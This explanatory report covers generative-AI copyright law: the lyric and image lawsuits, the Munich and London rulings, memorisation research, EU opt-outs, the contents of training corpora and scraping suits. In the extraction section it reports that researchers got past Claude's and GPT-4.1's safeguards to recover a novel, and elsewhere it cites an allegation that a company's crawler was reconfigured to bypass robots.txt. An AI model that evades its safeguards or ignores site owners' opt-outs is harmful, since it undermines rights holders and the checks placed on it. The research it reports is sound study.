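Anthropic replied in April that it had collected the lyrics in web text along with billions of other works. It argued that the person who types the request is the one who infringes, and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs in evidence, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Who prompted the outputs matters more for how often ordinary users got lyrics than for whether Claude could produce them. The publishers say that Anthropic added copyright guardrails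 only after they sued.

In their August reply, the publishers used Anthropic's account of the web text against it, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). They argued that if the company had no particular need for their lyrics, it had no justification for copying them. The authors suing OpenAI make a similar argument from *Warhol*. That argument is stronger here for any copying that helped Claude supply lyrics on request, because that use has the same purpose as the lyrics themselves. Anthropic's best answer is that Claude does thousands of other things, an argument Suno can't make.

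At a daylong hearing on 21 October 2026, Lee seemed open to finding that "mash-up" lyrics, which blend material from different songs, could be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not ruled as of the latest reports, from early November. Her focus on categories suggests that she may treat verbatim lyrics differently from new ones.

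Anthropic also faces newer suits. The same publishers filed a $3 billion case in January 2026 over sheet music and songbooks. On 4 November, a judge dismissed their claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Sony's and Warner's publishing companies have sued separately. Two of their four claims concern torrenting, so, as in *Bartz*, a win for Anthropic on training might not end the case.

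### Darth Vader and Bart Simpson

Midjourney makes pictures from written descriptions. Disney and Universal Pictures, a separate company from Universal Music, sued it in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. The studios say its models can draw their characters, including Bart Simpson and Darth Vader (Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*). The court is now hearing the suits together.

Copyright protects a distinctive character as well as the film it appears in, so a picture of Disney's Darth Vader on a surfboard can infringe even if it matches no frame of *Star Wars*. This gives the studios a much easier claim about outputs than the record labels, which can't object to a soundalike. The studios' claim is also easier than the news publishers' claim about summaries, because nobody owns the facts in a news story.

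Midjourney defends the training as fair use. It can point out that many of its pictures, such as a design for a kitchen, have nothing to do with films, so its claim to a different purpose is stronger than Suno's. But that defence wouldn't necessarily cover the pictures of Vader. Alsup said that infringing outputs would be a different case, and the Justice Department took a similar view in its statement supporting OpenAI.

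Like Anthropic, Midjourney has disputed its responsibility for what users make. It asked the court to cut the studios' secondary liability claims, which would hold it responsible for other people's infringement, citing the Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling in favour of internet providers. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

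Midjourney and the studios suing it have spent much of 2026 fighting over documents. In June a magistrate judge ordered the studios to disclose some of their own AI use. The order covered only images and video meant for consumers, so Midjourney asked for records of internal work such as storyboards. It argued that if the studios train on unlicensed material themselves, that would show an industry custom. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, called an earlier version of this request a fishing expedition and said they wanted only to stop Midjourney copying their films and shows. Evidence of a custom would make it harder for the studios to say that everyone else pays for a licence, though it wouldn't make the copying lawful.

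On 29 September the magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). The lawyers can then search for their clients' films directly, whereas the record labels began by using Suno's songs to infer what it had copied. The court has not ruled on fair use.

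Individual artists' lawsuits are further behind. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, illustrators are suing Midjourney and three other companies. Judge William Orrick has moved the hearing on summary judgment and class certification to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

### Why music differs from books

A few companies control most of the recorded music that people pay for. Universal and Sony say they own or exclusively control most of the world's most commercially valuable recordings, and Warner is the third major record company. Meta had struggled to find publishers that could license books, whereas Suno needed agreements with only Warner and a few smaller companies to release a licensed model within a year.

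Songwriters also have collecting societies, which license music for many members. Three of them, GEMA in Germany, Koda in Denmark and SOCAN in Canada, have sued Suno, and GEMA won in Munich in July 2026. GEMA has also sued OpenAI over lyrics. A developer can settle with a society and get permission for its whole repertoire, whereas Anthropic's settlement with authors covered only past copying of listed books.

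Music companies can also offer better evidence of lost licence fees, because they already license recordings to streaming services, games and fitness apps. The labels say that a business that needs a track could now generate a soundalike for almost nothing. Universal has since licensed recordings to ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, for a service that lets fans remix songs by participating artists (Universal Music Group, 2026). Lost fees for training are harder to use as evidence of harm. Chhabria refused to consider them in *Kadrey*, and the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the judge in the Udio case, disregards lost fees when a use is transformative. The new licences will therefore help Sony most if it first persuades the judge that using songs to generate songs isn't transformative.

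Dilution is easier to measure in music than in books. Streaming services pay musicians from shared royalty pools, so a label can count the plays that AI songs attract, while a novelist has to show that readers bought an AI-written book instead of hers.

The amounts may still be small. Anthropic pointed out that in March 2026 Universal told investors it saw no sign of AI songs materially diluting its royalties. That undercuts Universal's claims against both Anthropic and Suno, although a loss too small to matter to the world's largest music company could matter to an individual songwriter. Universal was also describing the period before v6, and the fourth factor covers potential harm as well as past harm.

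The Justice Department's statement could also weaken the dilution argument, because the department tells judges to ignore a model's outputs when they assess training. The department discusses only text and limits its reasoning to the OpenAI litigation, as Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI* pointed out, but Suno can ask Saylor to apply the same reasoning to recordings.

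Concentrated ownership also gives Suno a further defence against the labels, copyright misuse. Suno accuses them of "anticompetitive activities that extend an unlawful monopoly" over music. A court that accepted this could refuse to enforce their copyrights until the misuse stopped. Suno's deals with Warner and BMG weaken the accusation by showing that a developer can get licences from large music companies. However, Suno got Warner's licence only after Warner had sued it.

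## Whether a trained model contains copies: rulings in Munich and London

In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI, finding that its trained models contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA, the German collecting society that brought the case, later won against Suno in the same city. A week before the OpenAI ruling, a judge in London had ruled that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data. No US court has decided on a full record whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

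Whether a model contains copies matters to transformative use because developers compare training with Google's book scanning. If a model's weights contain a novel, publishing the model is more like distributing Google's scans than showing its search results.

A finding that the weights hold copies would not by itself defeat fair use, since Google also kept complete copies and won. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use partly because of the company's filters. Any company that keeps its model on its own servers can make the same argument, but a company that publishes open weights can't control what people do with them, because anyone can download and run them.

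### Calculating the odds of a passage

Asking a chatbot to recite a book is an unreliable test, because a refusal may only show that the filters work. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated probabilities instead. With open weights, anyone can see how likely the model thinks each possible next token is. The basic measurement works like this:

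1. Take 100 consecutive tokens from a book and give the model the first 50.
2. Look up the probability that the model assigns to the true 51st token, then to the true 52nd given everything before it, and so on to the 100th.
3. Multiply the 50 probabilities together. The result is the chance that the model would print the second half of the passage exactly.
4. Move a few characters along and repeat until the whole book is covered.

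Because the token probabilities are multiplied, a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance has only about one chance in 200 of getting all 50 right. To have an even chance of reproducing the passage, it must average about 98.6% per token. General knowledge of English doesn't produce probabilities that high on a passage from a novel, so a high score on this test is strong evidence that the weights retain the passage.

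The researchers applied their technique to 200 books and 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so completely that the researchers could extract almost the whole novel by giving the model the book's first few words.

In the first version of the paper, Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens across 42% of that novel. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13%. Kadrey is the lead plaintiff in the suit against Meta, which helps explain why the experts in that case recovered so little text.

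Repetition probably accounts for much of the gap. Training adjusts a model's weights a little each time it processes a passage, and the text of a famous book appears many times in pirated copies, fan sites, reviews and lists of quotations, while an obscure novel may appear once. Developers can remove duplicate documents, but finding every long quotation from *Harry Potter* on the web is harder.

Cooper and colleagues concluded that both sides in the lawsuits oversimplify. A developer can't truthfully claim that its model has only learned patterns if the model can produce a novel from its opening words, and a plaintiff shouldn't assume that a model holds her book because it holds J.K. Rowling's. This is a particular problem for class actions, because if a claim depends on memorisation, each author may need separate tests of each model, and most would find little.

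### Extraction from commercial products

The results for open-weight models don't show whether people can extract books from commercial products with safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025 by giving each a short phrase from the start of a book and asking it to continue. If the answer was close enough to the real text, the researchers kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had bypassed their safeguards.

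The share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered, counting only long passages that nearly matched the original, varied widely:

| Model | Safeguards bypassed | Share of the novel recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1's low figure doesn't show that the model had memorised less, because it eventually refused to continue. Extracting a text can prove that a model holds it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the text is absent. Extraction also sometimes failed with the other models and books. The companies have since replaced all four models.

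The Claude result weakens Alsup's comparison between Anthropic's filters and the limits on Google's snippets, because researchers extracted nearly a whole novel despite a safeguard. Anthropic could still answer, as Judge Leval did in *Google Books*, that no sensible reader would go to that trouble.

### Prompting a model with the book's own words

Developers object that these tests prompt the model with part of the text they are meant to extract. Someone who can type 50 tokens of a novel into a chatbot probably owns the novel, and few people use chatbots this way. OpenAI searched ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found almost no passages from the plaintiffs' books.

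The objection is sound on market harm, which depends on what customers receive, but much weaker on whether the weights contain a copy. A password-protected file is still a copy of a book, although nobody can read it without the password. The important question is how much of the text comes from the prompt. If a tester had to type half a passage to get the rest, the model would still contain the half it supplied, but a reader would gain little from it. When a few opening words yield a whole novel, almost all the text must have come from the model.

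Extraction also doesn't show whether a model contains copies of the many books it learned from but can't reproduce. For those books, the developer may be right that the model holds only general patterns of language.

### Munich: lyrics as probabilities

GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Helene Fischer's hit "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Short, simple requests for the lyrics were enough to make ChatGPT produce recognisable versions, some with mistakes.

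OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, and that their weights reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also said that users are responsible for the output because they write the prompts. The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. The judges concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the matches to be coincidence. They held that this was reproduction even though the text existed in the models only as numerical probabilities, because EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". They also held OpenAI responsible for the output, since it had chosen the training data and the prompts were simple.

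OpenAI relied on the EU's text-and-data-mining exception, which permits copying works for automated analysis. The judges accepted that this could cover the copies a developer makes while assembling a dataset, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping a song isn't necessary for analysing it and harms the songwriter's ability to earn money from it. Under this ruling, a company may train lawfully and still infringe if its model retains a particular text.

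OpenAI has appealed, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using some of them, including "Forever Young", during development. The court barred Suno from reproducing the songs or training on them without permission, and ordered it to disclose its profits from them. The court has not set damages, and the ruling isn't final.

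A US judge could agree with the Munich court that a model's weights contain copies and still reach a different result. The German judges could excuse OpenAI's conduct only under a listed exception, whereas a US judge would weigh the four fair use factors. Memorised text would count against the developer on two of those factors, the amount taken and market harm.

### London: what counts as an infringing copy

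Getty Images, one of the world's largest photograph libraries, sued Stability AI in London. Gould (2026) recounts in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that Getty accused the company of training the image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures without permission. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its main claims. It had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, where British copyright law would apply, and Stability had blocked the prompts behind the outputs Getty complained of.

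Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the model. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, importing or distributing an "infringing copy" in the course of business can infringe even if someone made the copy abroad. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs. This argument did not depend on the model containing the photographs, and Getty did not claim that it did.

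On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as software in the cloud. But she held that a model that "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)" was not a copy, even though exposure to the photographs had changed its weights. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over early versions of the model that had put Getty's watermarks on some pictures. Such watermarks appear because a model trained on many photographs with the same mark learns to reproduce it.

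The Munich and London rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the Munich judges found that the lyrics were in the model, while the London judge proceeded on the basis that the photographs were not. An English court with the evidence about *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B could follow Smith's reasoning and still find that the model was an infringing copy of that novel.

Under her ruling, a company can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain without infringing UK copyright in works the model has learned from but not memorised. Getty got permission to appeal, and in November 2026 it was due to ask the Court of Appeal to hold Stability liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal can't settle whether training in Britain infringes, because Getty abandoned that claim. The latest reports, from November, show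 no decision.

### The EU exception and its opt-out

On training, EU law gives permission in advance and lets owners withdraw it, whereas US fair use weighs the copier's purpose against the harm to owners. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

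Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations copy works for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. Article 4 extends the permission to anyone, including companies, on two main conditions. The copier must have lawful access to the work, and the owner must not have reserved the right to mine it. For material online, owners normally have to make the reservation machine-readable. A developer needs a licence to use a reserved work.

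Under Article 4, a developer doesn't have to show that its use is transformative, and it doesn't matter whether its product competes with the copyright owner's. Ross might have been better off under this rule if Thomson Reuters had failed to reserve its rights, but the Munich rulings show that judges may still disagree about what the rule permits. An owner who opts out properly doesn't need to prove lost sales, though Sarah Silverman and her co-plaintiffs lost to Meta because they lacked that proof.

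The opt-out works best for publishers who control their own websites. A newspaper can state its reservation in its robots.txt file, but a novelist usually can't do this for pirated copies of her book or long quotations on other people's sites. An opt-out also comes too late for works a developer has already copied lawfully, since the developer doesn't have to retrain its model.

### Models trained outside Europe

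Copyright is territorial, so US law governs the copying of a French novel onto servers in Virginia. A US company could therefore ignore the European opt-out and then sell the finished model in Paris. EU lawmakers tried to prevent this in the AI Act of 2024.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. According to Recital 106, part of the Act's introductory text, the copyright duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training took place. The lawmakers' stated aim was to prevent companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

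If regulators enforce this as written, OpenAI would still have to honor European publishers' opt-outs even if it wins before Judge Stein. A company would have to leave the opted-out works out of the model it sells everywhere, unless it is willing to train a separate model for Europe or stay out of that market.

The recital probably lacks the legal force to do this. Recitals help judges interpret a law but don't create duties of their own, and Article 53 requires compliance with EU copyright law, which doesn't normally apply to copying in Virginia. A developer could therefore argue that EU copyright law requires nothing of it when it trains outside the EU. The counterargument is that Article 53 refers specifically to opt-outs and would achieve little if companies could avoid them by training elsewhere.

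The European Commission enforces the AI Act's copyright duty and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't give publishers a copyright claim for training in another country. For now, much depends on a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that accept its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt and to keep their crawlers away from known pirate sites. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

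### Like Company v. Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU Court of Justice arose from a chatbot's summary of a news article. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites funded by advertising. In July 2023 one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the summary included a 25-metre pool and public criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article.

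Like Company sued under a right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles. A Budapest court asked the EU Court four questions, two of them about training. One was whether the exception in Article 4 covers training. *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, a post on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, called this "the billion-euro question" but described its connection to the facts as "spurious at best".

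Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, took a similar view in his opinion of 3 November 2026. He recommended that the judges decline to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and because training isn't an online use of a press publication. He answered them anyway for completeness, saying that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training on protected works, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026).

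*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the limits that Szpunar placed on this permission. Developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, or break technical protections. Owners can opt out through robots.txt or Google-Extended, Google's setting for this purpose. Even a sentence in a website's terms of use might be enough, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

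His condition on sources is stricter than Judge Chhabria's approach in *Kadrey*. It resembles Judge Alsup's treatment of Anthropic's pirated library but is harder to dispute, because Article 4 permits copying only with lawful access.

Szpunar concentrated on the chatbot's answers. He wrote that publishers have no monopoly on news, so a chatbot may repeat the facts in an article. It can infringe the publisher's right of reproduction if it got past a paywall or other technical barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. He thought Like Company's example probably failed this test, which is unsurprising because Gemini had invented much of the summary.

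He would hold the company that runs the chatbot responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or the company hasn't taken adequate steps to prevent it. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly agree to this use. OpenAI makes a related argument in New York. Publishers in Europe may find blocking harder to manage, since OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a shared robots.txt signal that covers training but not retrieval.

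Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the Court, although the judges often follow their advocates general. He also discussed the trained model itself and training outside the EU, but only hypothetically, and he called some of these views provisional. If the judges accept his advice on admissibility, they will decide neither issue, and OpenAI's appeal against GEMA could be the next chance for a German court to refer the question of memorisation to them. They are deliberating and have not set a date for judgment.

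## What each legal outcome would leave in a training corpus

A fair use ruling determines what a developer owes for the models it has already built and limits what it can use to train the next one. The effect on future models is hard to predict because the leading labs publish very little about their corpora, the collections of text they train on.

### What goes into a corpus

Most of the text in a large corpus comes from the web. Developers take it from Common Crawl or collect it with their own crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy the pages. They add books, news articles, code, conversations with their own users, and synthetic text written by an earlier model.

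OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text from public data, partnerships, synthetic data and human writing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same range and includes code and synthetic text. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* also lists licences, Anthropic's own products and human annotators as data sources.

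OpenAI and Anthropic published these summaries because Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires them. The European Commission's template has three size ranges for text, and the highest starts at 10 trillion tokens. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found an open model with only 3 billion parameters in the same range as Google's and OpenAI's flagships. Providers tick a box for each kind of source but don't say how much they took from it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials limited the detail to protect trade secrets.

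Providers are supposed to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025). In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which edition, so a newspaper can't check whether its pages were included.

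Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of GPT-6 Astra's text came from books. The *Bartz* settlement gives a rough idea of the scale. Its final list had 482,460 works, or some 63 billion tokens at about 130,000 tokens a book. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so the list would make up about 0.4% of a corpus that size. Even Anthropic's seven million pirated files, many of them duplicates, would make up about 6%.

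### Four possible outcomes

US courts could end up with any of the following rules, or with different ones in different circuits.

| Rule on training | What stays | What goes | What developers must buy | Models already trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair use whatever the source | Everything, including pirated books | Nothing | Only text they can't otherwise reach | Stay in use; owners can still sue over outputs |
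| Fair use only if the developer obtained its copies lawfully | Open web pages, bought books, licensed text | Files from shadow libraries | A copy of each book | Probably stay in use; the developer pays for the unlawful copies |
| Unfair where an owner proves harm to a market or to licensing | Text with no sales or licence fees to lose | Works whose owners prove harm | Licences for those works | Damages for those works, and possibly limits on the model |
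| Unfair in general | Public-domain, openly licensed and licensed text | Most web pages, news and modern books | Licences for nearly all modern text | All exposed to damages; developers license or retrain |

Even the Justice Department's position wouldn't guarantee that a developer could keep pirated books, because it covers only training. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria came closer to excusing pirated copies.

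Judge Alsup's approach in *Bartz* depends on how the developer got its copies. For books, a developer could comply by deleting its pirated files and buying copies, often second-hand. The approach is harder to apply to web pages. The plaintiffs complained only about books, so Alsup didn't have to decide whether a crawler obtains a page lawfully when the site's terms forbid scraping. If it doesn't, his approach would remove far more text from a training corpus than the pirated books supplied.

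A rule that requires proof of harm would mostly protect works that earn money, because a personal blog post has no sales to lose. Developers would have to guess which works to license, since harm would be proven in court years after training. Mills quotes the Third Circuit in *Ross* as saying that the market for headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing". If other judges count lost licensing fees as harm wherever owners have started to sell licences, harm will be easy for large publishers to prove but not for bloggers.

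No US judge who has ruled on generative AI has held that training is unfair in general. If that became the law, a developer could license work from newspapers and large publishers, but it couldn't find the owners of billions of ordinary web pages. Copyright covers those pages automatically, but most of their authors have never registered them and so can't claim statutory damages. A developer might well stop copying publishers' work and risk copying everyone else's.

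### What courts can do about existing models

Copyright owners usually ask for money, but under Section 502 of the Copyright Act they can also ask for an injunction, which could stop a company from offering a model or from training another on the same works. To get one, an owner has to show that money would not be an adequate remedy. This requirement is part of the test from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case that courts also apply to copyright, and it was one reason Judge Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics.

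Section 503 lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to reproduce them. Llama 3.1 70B, which can produce almost all of a *Harry Potter* novel, fits that wording much better than a model that has memorised none of the plaintiff's work. According to AI CERTs, video creators suing Snap want the court to impound any model trained on their clips, whether or not it can reproduce them.

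No US court has ordered a company to destroy a generative model for copyright infringement. Privacy law has a loose precedent from 2021, when the photo app Everalbum settled with the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to delete facial recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures.

A developer can't reliably remove one book from a finished model, because training spreads the book's influence across billions of weights. The developer can filter the output or train a new model without the book. Retraining a frontier model is expensive, but developers replace their models often. The suits against OpenAI cover models released between 2020 and 2024, and an order to withdraw them would hurt the company much less than an order against GPT-6.2 Astra. Suno replaced its disputed models with v6 before any US court had ruled on its training.

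### What books and news add

The labs probably value books more than the 0.4% figure suggests, given the trouble Meta and Anthropic took to get them. But Anthropic hasn't published a comparison showing how much worse Claude would be without them.

The most direct public test comes from Norway, where Javier de la Rosa and colleagues trained Norwegian models on data mixtures with and without publishers' material for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024). Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models' scores, while adding fiction seemed to lower them. Norwegian has much less web text than English, so books may matter more there. The fiction result also depends on what the researchers tested, since training on novels can improve a model's prose without improving its reading comprehension. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured prose writing.

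News is valuable mainly because it is recent, and a model can get recent facts through retrieval. If courts allowed training on news but restricted retrieval, a developer might be worse off than if they restricted training and allowed retrieval. Its model could answer questions about last year's news but would have trouble with today's.

### What a fair use win doesn't unlock

Fair use excuses some copying, but it doesn't require anyone to provide a copy. A newspaper can keep its articles behind a paywall, and a publisher can refuse to sell e-books to an AI company.

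A buyer may accept contract terms that are stricter than copyright law. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026), a paper for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that an e-book licence may forbid computational analysis that fair use would allow on the printed edition. A developer that expects to rely on fair use therefore has a reason to buy printed books and scan them, as Anthropic did.

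Websites also set terms for the use of their content. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court for scraping its users' posts to train Claude. It accused Anthropic of breaking the site's user agreement, interfering with its servers and disregarding the site's privacy promises to its users, but did not claim copyright infringement. Anthropic moved the suit to federal court, arguing that it was really about copying and that the Copyright Act therefore overrode the state claims. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*).

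Thompson decided only which court should hear the case, but her order is awkward for developers because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract.

Reddit had less success with state law in New York, where it sued the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge dismissed its claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they were essentially about unauthorised copying. A website's state-law claims seem more likely to succeed when they concern how a crawler gained access to the site.

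Many site owners began blocking AI crawlers in 2023, mostly through robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a large public dataset of web pages, and found that within a year sites had fully restricted about 5% of all its tokens and more than 28% of those from its most actively maintained sources.

News sites have gone furthest in blocking AI crawlers. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025. Only 9% of misinformation sites did so. A developer that obeys robots.txt may therefore collect a worse sample of the news than one that ignores it.

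Blocking is much less common among companies that want people to find them. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined the websites of 569 start-ups in November 2026 and found that only 18% mentioned any AI crawler in robots.txt, either to block it or to allow it.

Ignoring robots.txt may not break the law. Ziff Davis, one of the publishers suing OpenAI, alleged that OpenAI had reconfigured its crawler to bypass the files after employees found that obeying them hindered their work. Judge Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, assumed this was true and still refused to let Ziff Davis add the claim under section 1201, the ban on breaking technical protections. He reasoned that robots.txt keeps a crawler out only if the crawler's maker chooses to obey it. In an earlier ruling the same month he had called such instructions "merely requests", as quoted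 in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*

Congress added section 1201 to copyright law in 1998 to restrict the breaking of technical protections. It distinguishes access controls, which stop people from reaching a work, from copy controls, which let them reach it but not copy it. The law bans selling tools for breaking either kind, but breaking the control is itself illegal only for access controls, as Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026) explains. Udio and Suno relied on this distinction in their defence.

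Reddit's suit in New York concerns SearchGuard, a Google system that sends a small program to visitors it doesn't recognise. An ordinary browser runs the program without the user noticing, but bulk scrapers usually fail. Reddit alleges that SerpApi got past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results. In July 2026 the judge let most of the section 1201 claims go ahead. The defendants had argued that a barrier can't control access to pages that anyone can read. The judge answered with the example of a front door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents.

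In the same month, a California judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi. Mike Masnick reported on Techdirt that SearchGuard protects search results whether or not they contain copyrighted material, and that Google hadn't shown that copyright owners had authorised it. Google can refile. Reddit's complaint survived partly because it described the terms of its agreement with Google in more detail.

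YouTube's rolling cipher has produced the most suits. Judge Hellerstein let the claim against Udio proceed because courts had already treated the encryption on DVDs, which lets buyers watch a film only on licensed players, as an access control. Video creators have used the same theory in proposed class actions, including *Ted Entertainment Inc. v. Snap* (2026), which alleges that Snap scraped millions of videos. Judges have refused to dismiss the suits against four companies:

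- Snap in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026)
- Apple in October, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026)
- ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*
- the video generator Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*

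These are early rulings, in which judges assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. In July, the judge hearing a similar case against Nvidia asked whether it was really a copyright dispute (Miller, 2026, *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute*).

Appeals courts disagree about whether section 1201 applies when the copying itself is lawful. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit required a connection between breaking a technical protection and infringing copyright. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). So a developer in California could win on fair use and still owe damages for every video it unlocked. Under the Federal Circuit's approach, a fair use win might end the section 1201 claim too.

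News publishers are starting to combine these theories. Canadian publishers sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026 for breaching their websites' terms and for circumvention, according to Mills. Anthropic's stated policy is for its crawler to follow robots.txt and avoid pages that require a password or a CAPTCHA.

### Openly licensed text

If courts ruled against training in general, developers would first turn to text they already have permission to use. The largest such collection in English is probably the Common Pile v0.1 (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025), which draws on 30 sources. It includes court decisions, patents, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos released under open licences.

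The team left out anything whose licence bars commercial use. It also left out whole datasets when it couldn't trust the stated licence, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. For web pages, it searched Common Crawl for open licence notices and then checked the thousand largest sites by hand, because a notice may cover only a single photograph on the page.

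They then trained models on a filtered version of the collection and compared them with similarly sized models trained on the same number of tokens, most of them unlicensed.

| Model trained on open text | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 28 billion tokens | Identical models trained on the Pile and two sets of web text | Best on academic questions, clearly worse on everyday common sense |
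| 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 1 and others | Ahead on more than half the tests and far ahead on coding, but behind on everyday common sense |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | Llama 2 and others | Competitive overall, and strong on academic questions and coding |

The weakness in common sense is consistent with the collection's contents, which include many patents but few personal blogs, hobby sites or sports pages. For a developer that lost the open web, losing ordinary people's writing might therefore matter more than losing newspapers.

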